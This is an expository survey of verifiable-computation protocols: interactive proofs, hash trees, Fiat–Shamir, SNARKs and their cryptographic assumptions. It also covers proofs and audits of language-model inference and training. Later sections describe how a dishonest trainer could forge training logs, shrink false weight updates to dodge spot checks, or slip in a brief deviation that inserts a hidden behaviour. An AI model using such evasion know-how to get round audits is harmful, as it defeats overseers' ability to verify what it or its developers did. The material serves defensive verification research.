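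They also built a verifier that does not need to store the data. In the example, the verifier needs only W(2, 4), a weighted sum of the four inputs with weights 3, −4, −6 and 8. A client can choose the point (2, 4) in advance and keep it secret. As the client uploads each input, it multiplies the input by its weight and adds the result to a running total: 3 × 3 − 4 × 2 − 6 × 5 + 8 × 4 = 3. It can then delete the data and still check the computation.

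Thaler removed the prover's factor of log S for circuits with regular wiring. The following timings from 2013 compare this method with the earlier one on a single processor:

| Task | Earlier prover | Thaler's prover | Evaluating the circuit without a proof | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 512 × 512 matrices | 9,759 s | 38 s | 6.1 s | 0.10 s |
| Count the nonzero entries among 2²⁰ | 3,400 s | 17 s | 1.9 s | 0.20 s |

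The prover takes six to nine times as long as a program that only evaluates the circuit. For matrix multiplication, it takes 25 times as long as a standard program, which multiplied the two matrices in 1.5 seconds. In the counting task, a client that can store the whole list could count a million entries in milliseconds, so the protocol only helps clients that cannot.

In *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012), Thaler, Roberts and colleagues made the earlier prover 40 to 100 times faster by running it on a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once. Their program could handle large inputs because each step of the protocol involves only two layers of the circuit. A graphics processor made Thaler's 2013 prover about 30 times faster, so that it took less time than evaluating the circuit on an ordinary processor.

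Thaler found a protocol for matrix multiplication that doesn't use a circuit. If A, B and C = AB are n × n matrices, and the same letters stand for their multilinear polynomials, then C(x, y) is the sum of A(x, k) B(k, y) over all k, even at points x and y that are not row or column numbers. The verifier evaluates the claimed C at a random point and uses one sum-check of log₂ n rounds to reduce the claim to one value of A and one of B. The prover can compute the product with any algorithm, and then needs only about n² more steps for the proof. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, multiplication by the schoolbook method took 18 seconds, the proof added 0.13 seconds (less than 1%), and the verifier took 2.9 seconds. A client with a well-optimised multiplication program would save less time by delegating at this size, or none.

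Freivalds' check takes just as little computation for a single product, but the verifier must have the product. Raising a matrix to the 1,024th power takes ten squarings, and Freivalds' check would need all nine intermediate matrices. Thaler's protocol reduces a claim about each power to a claim about the one before, so the prover never sends the intermediate matrices. Thaler uses this to verify the diameter of a graph, the largest number of steps needed to get from one vertex to another. For a graph with a million vertices, the prover sends kilobytes instead of terabytes.

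All of these protocols use exact arithmetic, while scientific programs usually round their results. If the verifier tolerates small errors, a cheating prover could shrink a large error a little in every round until the verifier accepts it. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (November 2026), Das, Gupta and colleagues gave the first doubly efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier round. They keep every challenge on the unit circle of the complex plane, where they can bound how much an error shrinks, and set each layer's tolerance by working backwards from the input. Given the gate values, the prover needs about S log S operations.

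The drawback is the precision this requires. The verifier rejects every output whose error exceeds a chosen limit, but is guaranteed to accept only outputs that are far more accurate than the limit requires. For a circuit with 100 layers, 100 million gates and a soundness error of one in a million, the bound on this gap is more than 80,000 bits, ignoring constants, compared with 53 bits of precision in an ordinary double-precision number. That much precision is sufficient, but less may be enough.

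### What the guarantee covers

If the verifier accepts, the output is what the stated program produces on the stated input, except with the stated small probability. This holds for any prover, however much computing power it has. Cormode and colleagues contrast this with a system by Canetti and others that sends the same job to two servers and, if they disagree, finds the step where they diverge. That system's guarantee requires at least one server to be honest.

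The proof does not show that the program does what its author intended. If the program has a bug, an honest prover proves the buggy output. It also does not show how the prover found the answer. A matrix product, for example, is correct whichever algorithm produced it. Shu and colleagues, who use the layered protocol as one of their tests for language models, point out that it also does not prove that the prover knows anything hidden, because the circuit and its input are public.

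The verifier also needs an exact description of the computation. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check a task that the verifier can neither perform nor describe.

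## Short arguments that are sound only against bounded provers

The layered protocol saves the verifier time only on shallow circuits, and the prover and verifier must exchange messages for every layer. Cryptography removes both limits, but the result is an *argument*, which is sound only against provers too weak to break the cryptography. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to turn a PCP into a short argument. The prover writes the PCP, commits to it with a short string, and reveals only the few positions the verifier asks for.

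### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

A *hash function* maps long inputs to short outputs, typically 256 bits. It is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, but finding one by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for a good 256-bit function.

To build a *hash tree*, the prover writes the proof along the bottom, hashes neighbouring values in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the *root*, remains. The function H(a, b) = 10a + 3b + 5 modulo 101 is far too weak for real use, but it makes the steps easy to follow. For the eight-bit proof 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 it gives:

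| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Leaves 0 to 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Pairs | 8, 15, 15, 8 |
| Halves | 29, 78 |
| Root | 24 |

The prover sends the root, 24, and the verifier asks for leaf 5. The prover answers 0 and also sends the three values next to the path from that leaf to the root, which are 1 (leaf 4), 8 and 29. The verifier computes H(1, 0) = 15, H(15, 8) = 78 and H(29, 78) = 24, which matches the root.

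Suppose the prover sees the question and then wants to change its answer to 1. If it sends the same three neighbours, the verifier computes 18, 7 and 13, and rejects because the root is 24. To pass, the prover must also change a neighbour. If it sends 99 in place of 8, the verifier computes H(18, 99) = 78 and reaches 24 again. But then (15, 8) and (18, 99) have the same output, which is a collision. Any prover that can justify two different answers for one leaf has found a collision, because the two paths begin with different values and end at the same root, so at some step different inputs must give the same output. The prover can find a collision in the toy function by solving a linear equation, but it has no feasible way to find one in a good 256-bit function.

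### Kilian's protocol

The protocol takes four messages. The verifier sends a hash function picked at random from a family, so that nobody can have prepared a collision in advance. The prover writes the PCP and sends the root of its hash tree. The verifier then tosses coins and sends the results, and the prover opens the positions they select.

For a PCP of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, the prover sends each requested bit with 30 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total. Håstad's verifier must read 60 bits to reach a soundness error below one in a million, so the prover sends about 58 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the PCP adds only one hash to each answer.

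The protocol is sound because a fast prover that often succeeded with a false claim would give a fast way to find collisions. We could run the prover until it has sent the root, then restart it from that point many times with different coins and collect all its answers. If two answers for the same position differ, they reveal a collision. If they never differ, they belong to one fixed string that the PCP verifier accepts more often than the PCP's soundness allows. The restarts are only part of this proof, and the real verifier asks once.

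A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and cheat. Nobody expects to avoid this for all of NP with so little communication. Goldreich and Håstad showed that if a problem has a public-coin proof with statistical soundness in which the two sides exchange c bits in total, a randomised algorithm can solve it in roughly 2^O(c) steps. If all of NP had such proofs with c bounded by a power of log n, every problem in NP would have a randomised quasipolynomial algorithm.

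### Removing the interaction

In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the verifier's messages by applying a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986. The prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses the output in place of the verifier's coins. It then sends the root and the opened positions in a single message. The verifier recomputes the hash to check that the prover used the right coins. The prover can publish the message once, and anyone can check it later.

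The usual justification treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, a random function that all parties can query but nobody can describe by a program. In this model, the prover learns the coins only after fixing the root.

But the prover can try again. If the coins select a position that exposes the lie, it changes an unimportant bit of its false PCP, recomputes 30 hashes, and gets a new root and new coins. With a soundness error of one in a million, it succeeds after about a million attempts, which take a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The verifier sees none of the failures, whereas in Kilian's protocol it sees every one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ as sufficient when the verifier is present, while a non-interactive system it uses for comparison aims for 2⁻¹²⁸. A cheating prover that can make a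 trillion attempts a second needs about one second to make 2⁴⁰ attempts and about 10¹⁹ years to make 2¹²⁸. If each run of the PCP verifier has an error of 1/2, reducing the total error from one in a million to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 128 runs instead of 20 and makes the argument 6.4 times as long.

Protocols with many rounds need more care. Suppose a protocol runs a test with error 1/2 in each of twenty successive rounds. A cheating prover fools a live verifier with probability about one in a million. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can retry each round until it succeeds before moving on to the next, so it needs only about 40 attempts in all. The protocol must therefore remain sound against a prover who can return to any earlier point and draw new challenges, a condition called *state-restoration soundness*. In sum-check, this means that the error in each round must be tiny. A prime near 2⁶¹ is enough for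 a live verifier, but a non-interactive version aiming for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ has to draw its challenges from a field of more than 2¹²⁸ elements.

### SNARGs, SNARKs and interactive oracle proofs

A *SNARG* (succinct non-interactive argument) is a single message, much shorter than the computation, that convinces the verifier of a claim. A *SNARK* is a SNARG of *knowledge*. It shows that a certificate exists and also that the prover has one, meaning that an efficient program could extract the certificate from any prover that convinces the verifier. The difference matters for a claim such as "I know an input with this hash", because such an input almost certainly exists whether or not the prover knows it.

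Classical PCPs are too long for practical use, so most modern systems begin with an *interactive oracle proof* (IOP). The prover sends several long messages, and the verifier replies to each with random challenges but reads only a few positions of each message. A PCP is an IOP with one long message. To get a SNARG, the prover hashes each long message in its own tree and derives the challenges from the roots. Designers write the computation as polynomial equations and reduce these, often by sum-check, to claims about a polynomial's values at random points. They then use a method for committing to a polynomial and proving its values to check those claims.

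One such method uses only hashing. It relies on FRI, a test that Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published in 2018. FRI checks whether a table of values comes from a low-degree polynomial by repeatedly folding it in half. Take f = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³. Its even coefficients give 1 + 3Y and its odd ones give 2 + 4Y. The verifier draws 5 at random, and the prover adds five times the second polynomial to the first to get 11 + 23Y, which has half as many coefficients as f. To check this step, the verifier reads f(2) = 49 and f(−2) = −23. Half their sum is 13, and their difference divided by 4 is 18, so the folded polynomial should equal 13 + 5 × 18 = 103 at Y = 2² = 4, which matches 11 + 23 × 4. One more fold leaves only a constant.

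The other common method uses *elliptic curves*, sets of points that one can add together. It is easy to compute the multiple sG from a point G and a number s, but recovering s from sG is the *discrete logarithm problem*, which is hard on well-chosen curves. Someone picks a secret s, publishes G, sG, s²G and so on, and deletes s. A prover can then compute P(s)G for its polynomial P without knowing s. This point, which takes up 48 bytes on a common curve, is the commitment.

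Suppose P = X² + 3X + 2 and the secret is 10, so the commitment hides P(10) = 132. The prover wants to show that P(4) = 30. Since P − 30 = (X − 4)(X + 7), it sends the hidden value of X + 7 at the secret, which is 17. The verifier checks that (10 − 4) × 17 = 132 − 30 using a *pairing*, an operation that can multiply two hidden numbers once. If the prover falsely claims that P(4) = 31, dividing P − 31 by X − 4 leaves a remainder. To pass the check, the prover would have to send the hidden value of 101/6, which it can't compute without the secret. Anyone who knows the secret can prove any value. To reduce this risk, many people usually generate the secret jointly, so that it stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes their share.

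The main families differ in what they assume and in how long their proofs are:

| Commitment | Main assumption | Secret setup | Typical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with pairings | discrete logarithms and related problems are hard | yes | 192 bytes for Groth's 2016 system on a common curve |
| Hash trees | the hash function behaves like a random oracle | no | tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
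| Lattices | short vectors in certain grids of points are hard to find | no | tens of kilobytes |

Checking such a proof takes milliseconds or less. The verifier for WHIR, a 2025 successor to FRI, typically runs in a few hundred microseconds. Producing a proof takes longer. Flock, a recent hash-based system, proves many evaluations of the BLAKE3 hash function at once. On one processor core, Guan and colleagues measured proving times of 0.09 seconds for 256 basic steps of the function, 0.48 seconds for 16,384, and 19.8 seconds for about a million.

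### Proving that a processor ran a program

Designers can avoid writing new equations for each program by writing them once for a whole processor. Succinct's SP1 Hypercube, for example, proves the execution of programs compiled for the RISC-V instruction set. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes how the system records an execution in tables with one row per instruction. A row has 34 columns for an addition and 247 for a division, and polynomial equations relate the entries. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation reported that systems of this kind could prove 99% of the Ethereum blockchain's blocks in under ten seconds on its target hardware. Microsoft's Magnetar also accepts programs in standard languages (Setty, 2026, *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs*).

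A valid proof shows that the equations hold, so a mistake in the equations matters as much as broken cryptography. Succinct and the security firm Nethermind used Lean to check the equations for 62 SP1 instructions, one step at a time. They assumed without proof that the parts connecting the steps work. A standard test suite later exposed a fault in one jump instruction. The specification requires the target address to be rounded, but SP1 does not round it. Some legitimate jumps therefore have no valid proof, which is a failure of completeness. The Lean theorem for that instruction assumed that the address was valid, so it did not cover the fault.

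Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor found a soundness bug in a library for OpenVM, a similar system. The bug let a dishonest prover pass off any false equation between pairings as true. The developers have fixed the library. The proving system itself was sound, and programs that did not use the library were unaffected.

### What follows from standard assumptions

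A random oracle is an idealisation, so theorists have looked for SNARGs whose soundness follows from the hardness of a well-studied problem. In 2021, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin constructed one that works for every polynomial-time computation, assuming that *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations modulo some q, each of which is off by a small random amount. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve the equations.

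The prover commits to the computer's memory after every step and gives a *batch argument*, a proof that all the steps are correct that is barely longer than a proof for one. The batch argument uses the Fiat–Shamir method with a special hash function. At each stage only a few challenges would help a cheating prover, and under the LWE assumption nobody can feasibly find a message that hashes to one of them.

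The soundness proof relies on a commitment that can be set up to reveal its content at one secretly chosen step. The prover cannot tell which step, so it cannot behave differently there. If the memory after step i is correct and the argument for the next step is valid, so is the memory after step i + 1. The proof moves the secret position along the computation, one step at a time, to show that the output is correct.

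This reasoning needs a correct memory content for each step, which a deterministic computation has. A claim in NP can have many certificates or none, so there is no fixed content to compare with. Gentry and Wichs proved in 2011 that if the prover may choose its claim after seeing the public setup, no efficient reduction that uses the cheating prover only as a black box can derive the soundness of SNARGs for all of NP from a *falsifiable* assumption. An assumption is falsifiable if it could be refuted in a simple game with an efficient referee. Deployed SNARKs therefore rely on idealised models or on stronger assumptions. Security proofs can also contain mistakes. zkSecurity, a company that audits cryptographic software, reports that Google researchers used Gemini to find a bug in another paper on SNARGs from LWE.

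### Fiat–Shamir with a real hash function

Theorists had long ago designed protocols to be sound with a random oracle but unsound with every real hash function. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a natural protocol, the layered protocol for circuits, can fail in the same way. They construct, for any hash function, a circuit for which a prover can give a convincing proof of a false output.

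This happens because a real hash function is a program, so a circuit can compute it and refer to the challenges that the prover will face, which is impossible with a random oracle. The result applies only to the Fiat–Shamir version, since the layered protocol with a live verifier remains sound for these circuits too.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), takes it as a warning that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are insecure in reality. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds it exciting as theory but calls the situations "still highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks. Both views are reasonable, because the attack works on an ordinary protocol but needs an unusual circuit. The risk is small for a client who wrote the program, and greater for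 a service that accepts proofs about strangers' programs, since a malicious program may look harmless. Designers can respond by choosing a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, studies the limits of the method for R1CS, a format many SNARKs use for their equations.

### How far from a polynomial is far enough

In hash-based systems, the problem is instead how many positions the verifier has to read. These systems usually merge several tables into one by a random combination before testing, as FRI does with the even and odd halves. This is safe only if a table far from every polynomial almost always makes the combination far from every polynomial too. If the combination is at distance δ from the nearest polynomial, t random queries all miss the errors with probability (1 − δ)^t, so the verifier needs fewer queries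 when the guarantee holds for larger δ.

Shaw (2026), in *Pinning*, sets out what mathematicians knew in June 2026. Suppose the table is four times as long as the list of the polynomial's coefficients. The last column gives the queries needed for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, counting only the chance that all of them miss:

| Distance δ | Is merging safe? | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8, where at most one polynomial is that close | yes, proven | 189 |
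| up to 1/2, the *Johnson radius* | yes, proven | 128 |
| between 1/2 and 3/4 | open | 64 to 128 |
| 3/4, the *capacity* | no, refuted | 64 |

Many designers had assumed that merging was safe almost up to capacity, because the assumption let them halve the number of queries and so shorten the proof. In November 2025 three groups independently refuted the conjectures at capacity. The refutations don't provide a way to forge proofs. But designers can now prove an error bound no better than about 2⁻⁶⁴ from 64 queries, and a well-funded attacker who can retry offline might manage 2⁶⁴ attempts.

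The obvious remedy is to make more queries. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation asked the designers of its proof systems to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. The theory for distances up to the Johnson radius is also more reliable now, because Shaw used Lean to re-examine an influential 2020 proof, found a hidden assumption in one step, and repaired the proof.

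### Elliptic curves

On 28 October 2026, soon after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, researchers in Bochum released a preprint that uses the new methods to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. kjfriedo reports in the Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that the expected running time is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) for curves over a b-bit prime field. Earlier general methods took about 2^(b/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for the widely used 256-bit curve P-256.

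The new bound matters only for very large b. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, the formula gives 2¹⁵² steps for 256 bits, more than the old method needs. Under these assumptions, the new algorithm would be faster only beyond 65,536 bits. A follow-up paper from Zhejiang University removes the randomness from the algorithm. Kanno (菅野, 2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through its steps for P-256 and found that one of them takes far more work than the entire old attack. Kanno sees no reason to lower the security estimate for P-256, but does not rule out faster versions.

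Other discoveries, whose details are secret, may matter more. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed findings to the government that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai (2026) collects the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Eight technology companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible, while British officials saw no immediate threat. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports an unconfirmed rumour that an N-bit curve provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. If it is true, a 256-bit curve offers 85 bits, and an attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit curve would restore 128 bits.

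For SNARKs with a secret setup, such an attack would only have to recover the setup's secrets once, and the attacker could then forge any number of proofs. A verifier could still trust proofs it received before the attack was feasible, whereas old encrypted messages can be stored and decrypted later. Hash-based systems do not use elliptic curves, but some shorten their final proof by wrapping it in a pairing-based one, which is only as sound as its curve.

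### Lattices

Many designers who want to avoid both elliptic curves and the long proofs of hash-based systems have turned to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice problems. The main paper's title, as given in Gagliardoni's *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger* (2026), announces quasipolynomial quantum algorithms for certain lattices, including some built from *power-of-two cyclotomic rings*. Many lattice-based proof systems use these rings for speed.

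Gagliardoni thinks the announcement did not live up to the rumours. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM, the American standard for post-quantum encryption, but expects the attack to improve. ML-KEM relies on a structured form of LWE. Plain LWE, the assumption behind the SNARGs of Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, has less structure for an attack to exploit. The results are therefore a more immediate concern for practical lattice-based SNARKs than for these SNARGs, and designers of such SNARKs have to check whether the attack applies to their choice of lattice.

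Some designers hedge by supporting more than one cryptographic method. LayerZero's proof system Jolt Pro already included Akita, a lattice-based method, and on 29 November the company announced a hash-based prover as a second option (Chowdhary, 2026, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*). In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) likewise concludes that in cryptography generally, being able to switch algorithms quickly matters more than trusting any one of them.

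Guan and colleagues go further and question whether SNARGs are a prudent choice for overseeing AI models, since AI itself keeps challenging the assumptions SNARGs rely on. A verifier that controls the machine running the prover can rewind the prover instead of relying on a hash tree, and rewinding needs no cryptography. When they tried this with the protocol behind Flock, the prover ran about twice as fast as the original.

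## Proving that a neural network was run or trained as claimed

A customer who sends a question to a language model on someone else's computers usually cannot tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a routing service that swaps in another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the customer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that a provider could cut an answer short or use different random numbers from those it promised. Inspectors have a similar problem when they test a model whose *weights*, the numbers set by training, are a trade secret, because they need to know that the replies come from that model. They may also want to know whether a company's training run went as declared.

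All of them need evidence that the declared computation took place. Such evidence does not show that the output is true or safe. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an honest provider can prove that this model gave that answer, even though it is wrong.

### From a forward pass to a circuit

A language model splits text into *tokens*, words or pieces of words. In a *forward pass*, it turns each token into a list of numbers, sends the lists through dozens of layers, and produces a score for every possible next token. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which sum-check verifies efficiently. The provider commits to the weights once. For each reply, the proof works backwards through the layers, as in the layered-circuit protocol, and checks each layer against the committed weights.

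The steps between the multiplications are harder to prove, because a circuit over a finite field can only add and multiply. One such step is rounding, which keeps the numbers from growing at every layer. Suppose the model divides 1,000 by 64 and rounds down. The prover supplies the quotient 15 and the remainder 40, and the proof has to establish that 64 × 15 + 40 = 1,000 and that the remainder is between 0 and 63. Without this range check, the prover could claim a quotient of 14 and a remainder of 104. *zkGPT* also uses range checks for division and square roots, where some earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of constraints.

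One way to check a range is to show that each number appears in a table of allowed values. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, do this for many numbers at once. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5 and 2, and the table contains 1, 2 and 5. The prover states how often each table entry occurs, and shows that

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 2) = 0/(X + 1) + 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5)

at a random X. If one of the numbers were 3, the left side would include 1/(X + 3). Nothing on the right could match it, so the two sides would differ at nearly every X.

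This test has a loophole in a field with p elements, because p copies of 1/(X + 3) add up to zero. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, so it splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion.

Models use *softmax* in every layer to compute how much attention each token gives to the others. It turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Every output depends on the whole row, so a table of all possible inputs would be far too large. Sun and colleagues have the prover subtract the same number from every score in a row so that the exponentials add up to 1, and the proof checks that sum. Each output is then the exponential of a single number, whose digits they split into groups, with a table for each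 group. If the exponents have six digits, for example, two tables with 1,000 entries each can replace one table with a million.

Another problem is that ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change all the later ones. The same model and prompt can therefore produce different outputs even when run honestly, but a proof requires one exactly defined function.

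Solberg replaces the model with an exact integer version, which the provider then has to use for its customers. All sums must stay small enough for the field, since numbers that differ by p are equivalent in the proof. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, has the same top-ranked token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. But for two newer Qwen3 models, the integer versions score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a maths test. The proof covers only the integer version, so a customer has to judge separately whether that version is good enough.

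### What a proof of inference costs

zkLLM was the first specialised proof system for large language models. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, the prover took 803 seconds on a graphics processor and the verifier about 4 seconds. The proof was 188 kilobytes long. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the provider only has to do that once.

Proving took about 0.4 seconds per token, since a single forward pass over the finished text gives the model's scores at every position. The commitment can also be reused. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, mistakenly treats the proving and commitment times above as per-token figures, and so arrives at 18 days of proving and 23 days of committing for a reply of 2,000 tokens.

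Later systems are much faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list DeepProve, which proves whole generated texts from the small model GPT-2 at up to 174 tokens per minute on ordinary processors, with a verifier that takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. They also list the commercial system Attestable, which proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. In November 2026, Solberg published Sable and Anthropic published FlashProve.

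| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 0.39 s | 0.19 MB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 0.68 s | 0.10 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 s | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.023 s | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB |

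Xia and colleagues caution that such figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and text lengths differ. For example, zkGPT ran on an ordinary processor, while Sable used a recent graphics processor. Even so, the overhead of proving has clearly fallen. In early 2025, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verde* that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Solberg estimates that a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

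Much of the remaining overhead comes from the amount of data, because a proof has to account for every intermediate value as well as the output. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers, too many to fit in the memory of the graphics processor or its host computer. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values instead of storing them. Xia and colleagues also point out that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits.

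The systems also prove different things. By Solberg's account, a FlashProve proof normally covers a single token, the model's top choice after 1,024 tokens of text. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes among likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the entire reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, but Sable's are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens, which is more reasonable for an auditor than for a chatbot user.

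### Proving each step of training

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how to change the weights, and an update that changes them. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These steps change only a small set of weights added to the model. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

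Proofs of ordinary training so far cover only much smaller models. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, according to *zkLLMPoT*. For now, an inspector of a large training run therefore has to rely on evidence that takes less computation to produce.

### Re-running parts of a training log

A trainer can keep a log of *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, together with the data used between them. To check the training between two checkpoints, the verifier loads the first, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the second. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if the distance between the recomputed weights and the logged ones never exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold allows for rounding differences between machines, but it also lets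 a forger log weights that differ from the recomputed ones by up to that amount.

The verifier in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most during each pass through the data. Honest training usually changes the weights gradually, so a sudden jump to someone else's model would stand out. But a forger who knows how the segments are chosen can make the false changes smaller than the genuine ones.

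Choosing segments at random avoids this weakness. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to the checkpoints with a hash tree. Public randomness, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The trainer can delete the other checkpoints after each draw, so the log never has to hold more than one pass through the data plus the selected segments.

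Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs ten, using 1% of the compute needed for training. If the trainer faked half the segments, it escapes detection about once in a thousand times. If it faked 1% of them, the verifier catches it only about 10% of the time, and a single false segment has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. The method is therefore good at showing that most of the declared work took place but much worse at ruling out a brief deviation, which may be all a trainer needs to insert a hidden behaviour.

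Some early schemes accept forged training logs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two checks. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which leaves it less freedom to make a false log fit afterwards. The verifier also checks for temporary *overfitting*, in which a model does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such effect on the data the trainer lists, the trainer probably did not use that data. In experiments, these checks caught all the attacks then known from research on proof-of-learning.

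A log only covers the runs that a trainer chooses to declare. As a remedy, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. An inspector could later retrieve these, and the owner would have to show which declared run each snapshot came from. Governments would also have to monitor the supply of chips, since an inspector cannot examine a chip that nobody knows about.

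Even a complete and accurate log shows only how the company produced the model. If training on the declared data makes the model give dangerous advice, every segment will still pass its check.

### Two servers and a referee

A client that can hire two servers, at least one of them honest, can avoid sampling by using the two-server system mentioned earlier, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2011. The servers commit to their intermediate states, and a weak referee uses binary search to find the first step where they diverge, which takes about 30 rounds for a billion steps. The referee then repeats only that step to see which server was wrong.

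Arun and colleagues adapted this to neural networks in a system called Verde. Suppose two servers disagree about the result of 8,000 training steps, and each has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. The hashes of their checkpoints match at step 5,200 but not at step 5,600. Both servers re-run these 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20, and find that they diverge between steps 5,340 and 5,360. They then re-run those 20 steps and find that they first differ at step 5,347. Each server has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run.

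A single training step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to repeat, so the servers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within the step. The referee looks for the first operation where the hashes differ. If the servers agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee repeats that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

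Unlike random spot-checks, this procedure finds even a single wrong operation if it changes the result. But it requires honest servers to get exactly the same results, which floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that performs additions in the same fixed order on different graphics processors. Running a Llama model with 8 billion weights this way took 98% longer than usual. Two servers together therefore use about four times the computing time of an ordinary run, still far less than a cryptographic proof requires. The 2025 version of the library runs on only one graphics processor per server, while companies train large models on many at once.

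The guarantee fails if both servers are dishonest and agree on a false result. Arun and colleagues note that servers in the same data centre could also have the same fault. A mistake in the model causes no dispute, because two honest servers will return the same wrong answer.

### Sampling the inside of a forward pass

A client with only one server can spot-check the forward pass. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to the *activation* of every neuron, the number the neuron computes from its inputs. Checking neurons at random does not work well. In the paper's experiments, discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the final output was wrong.

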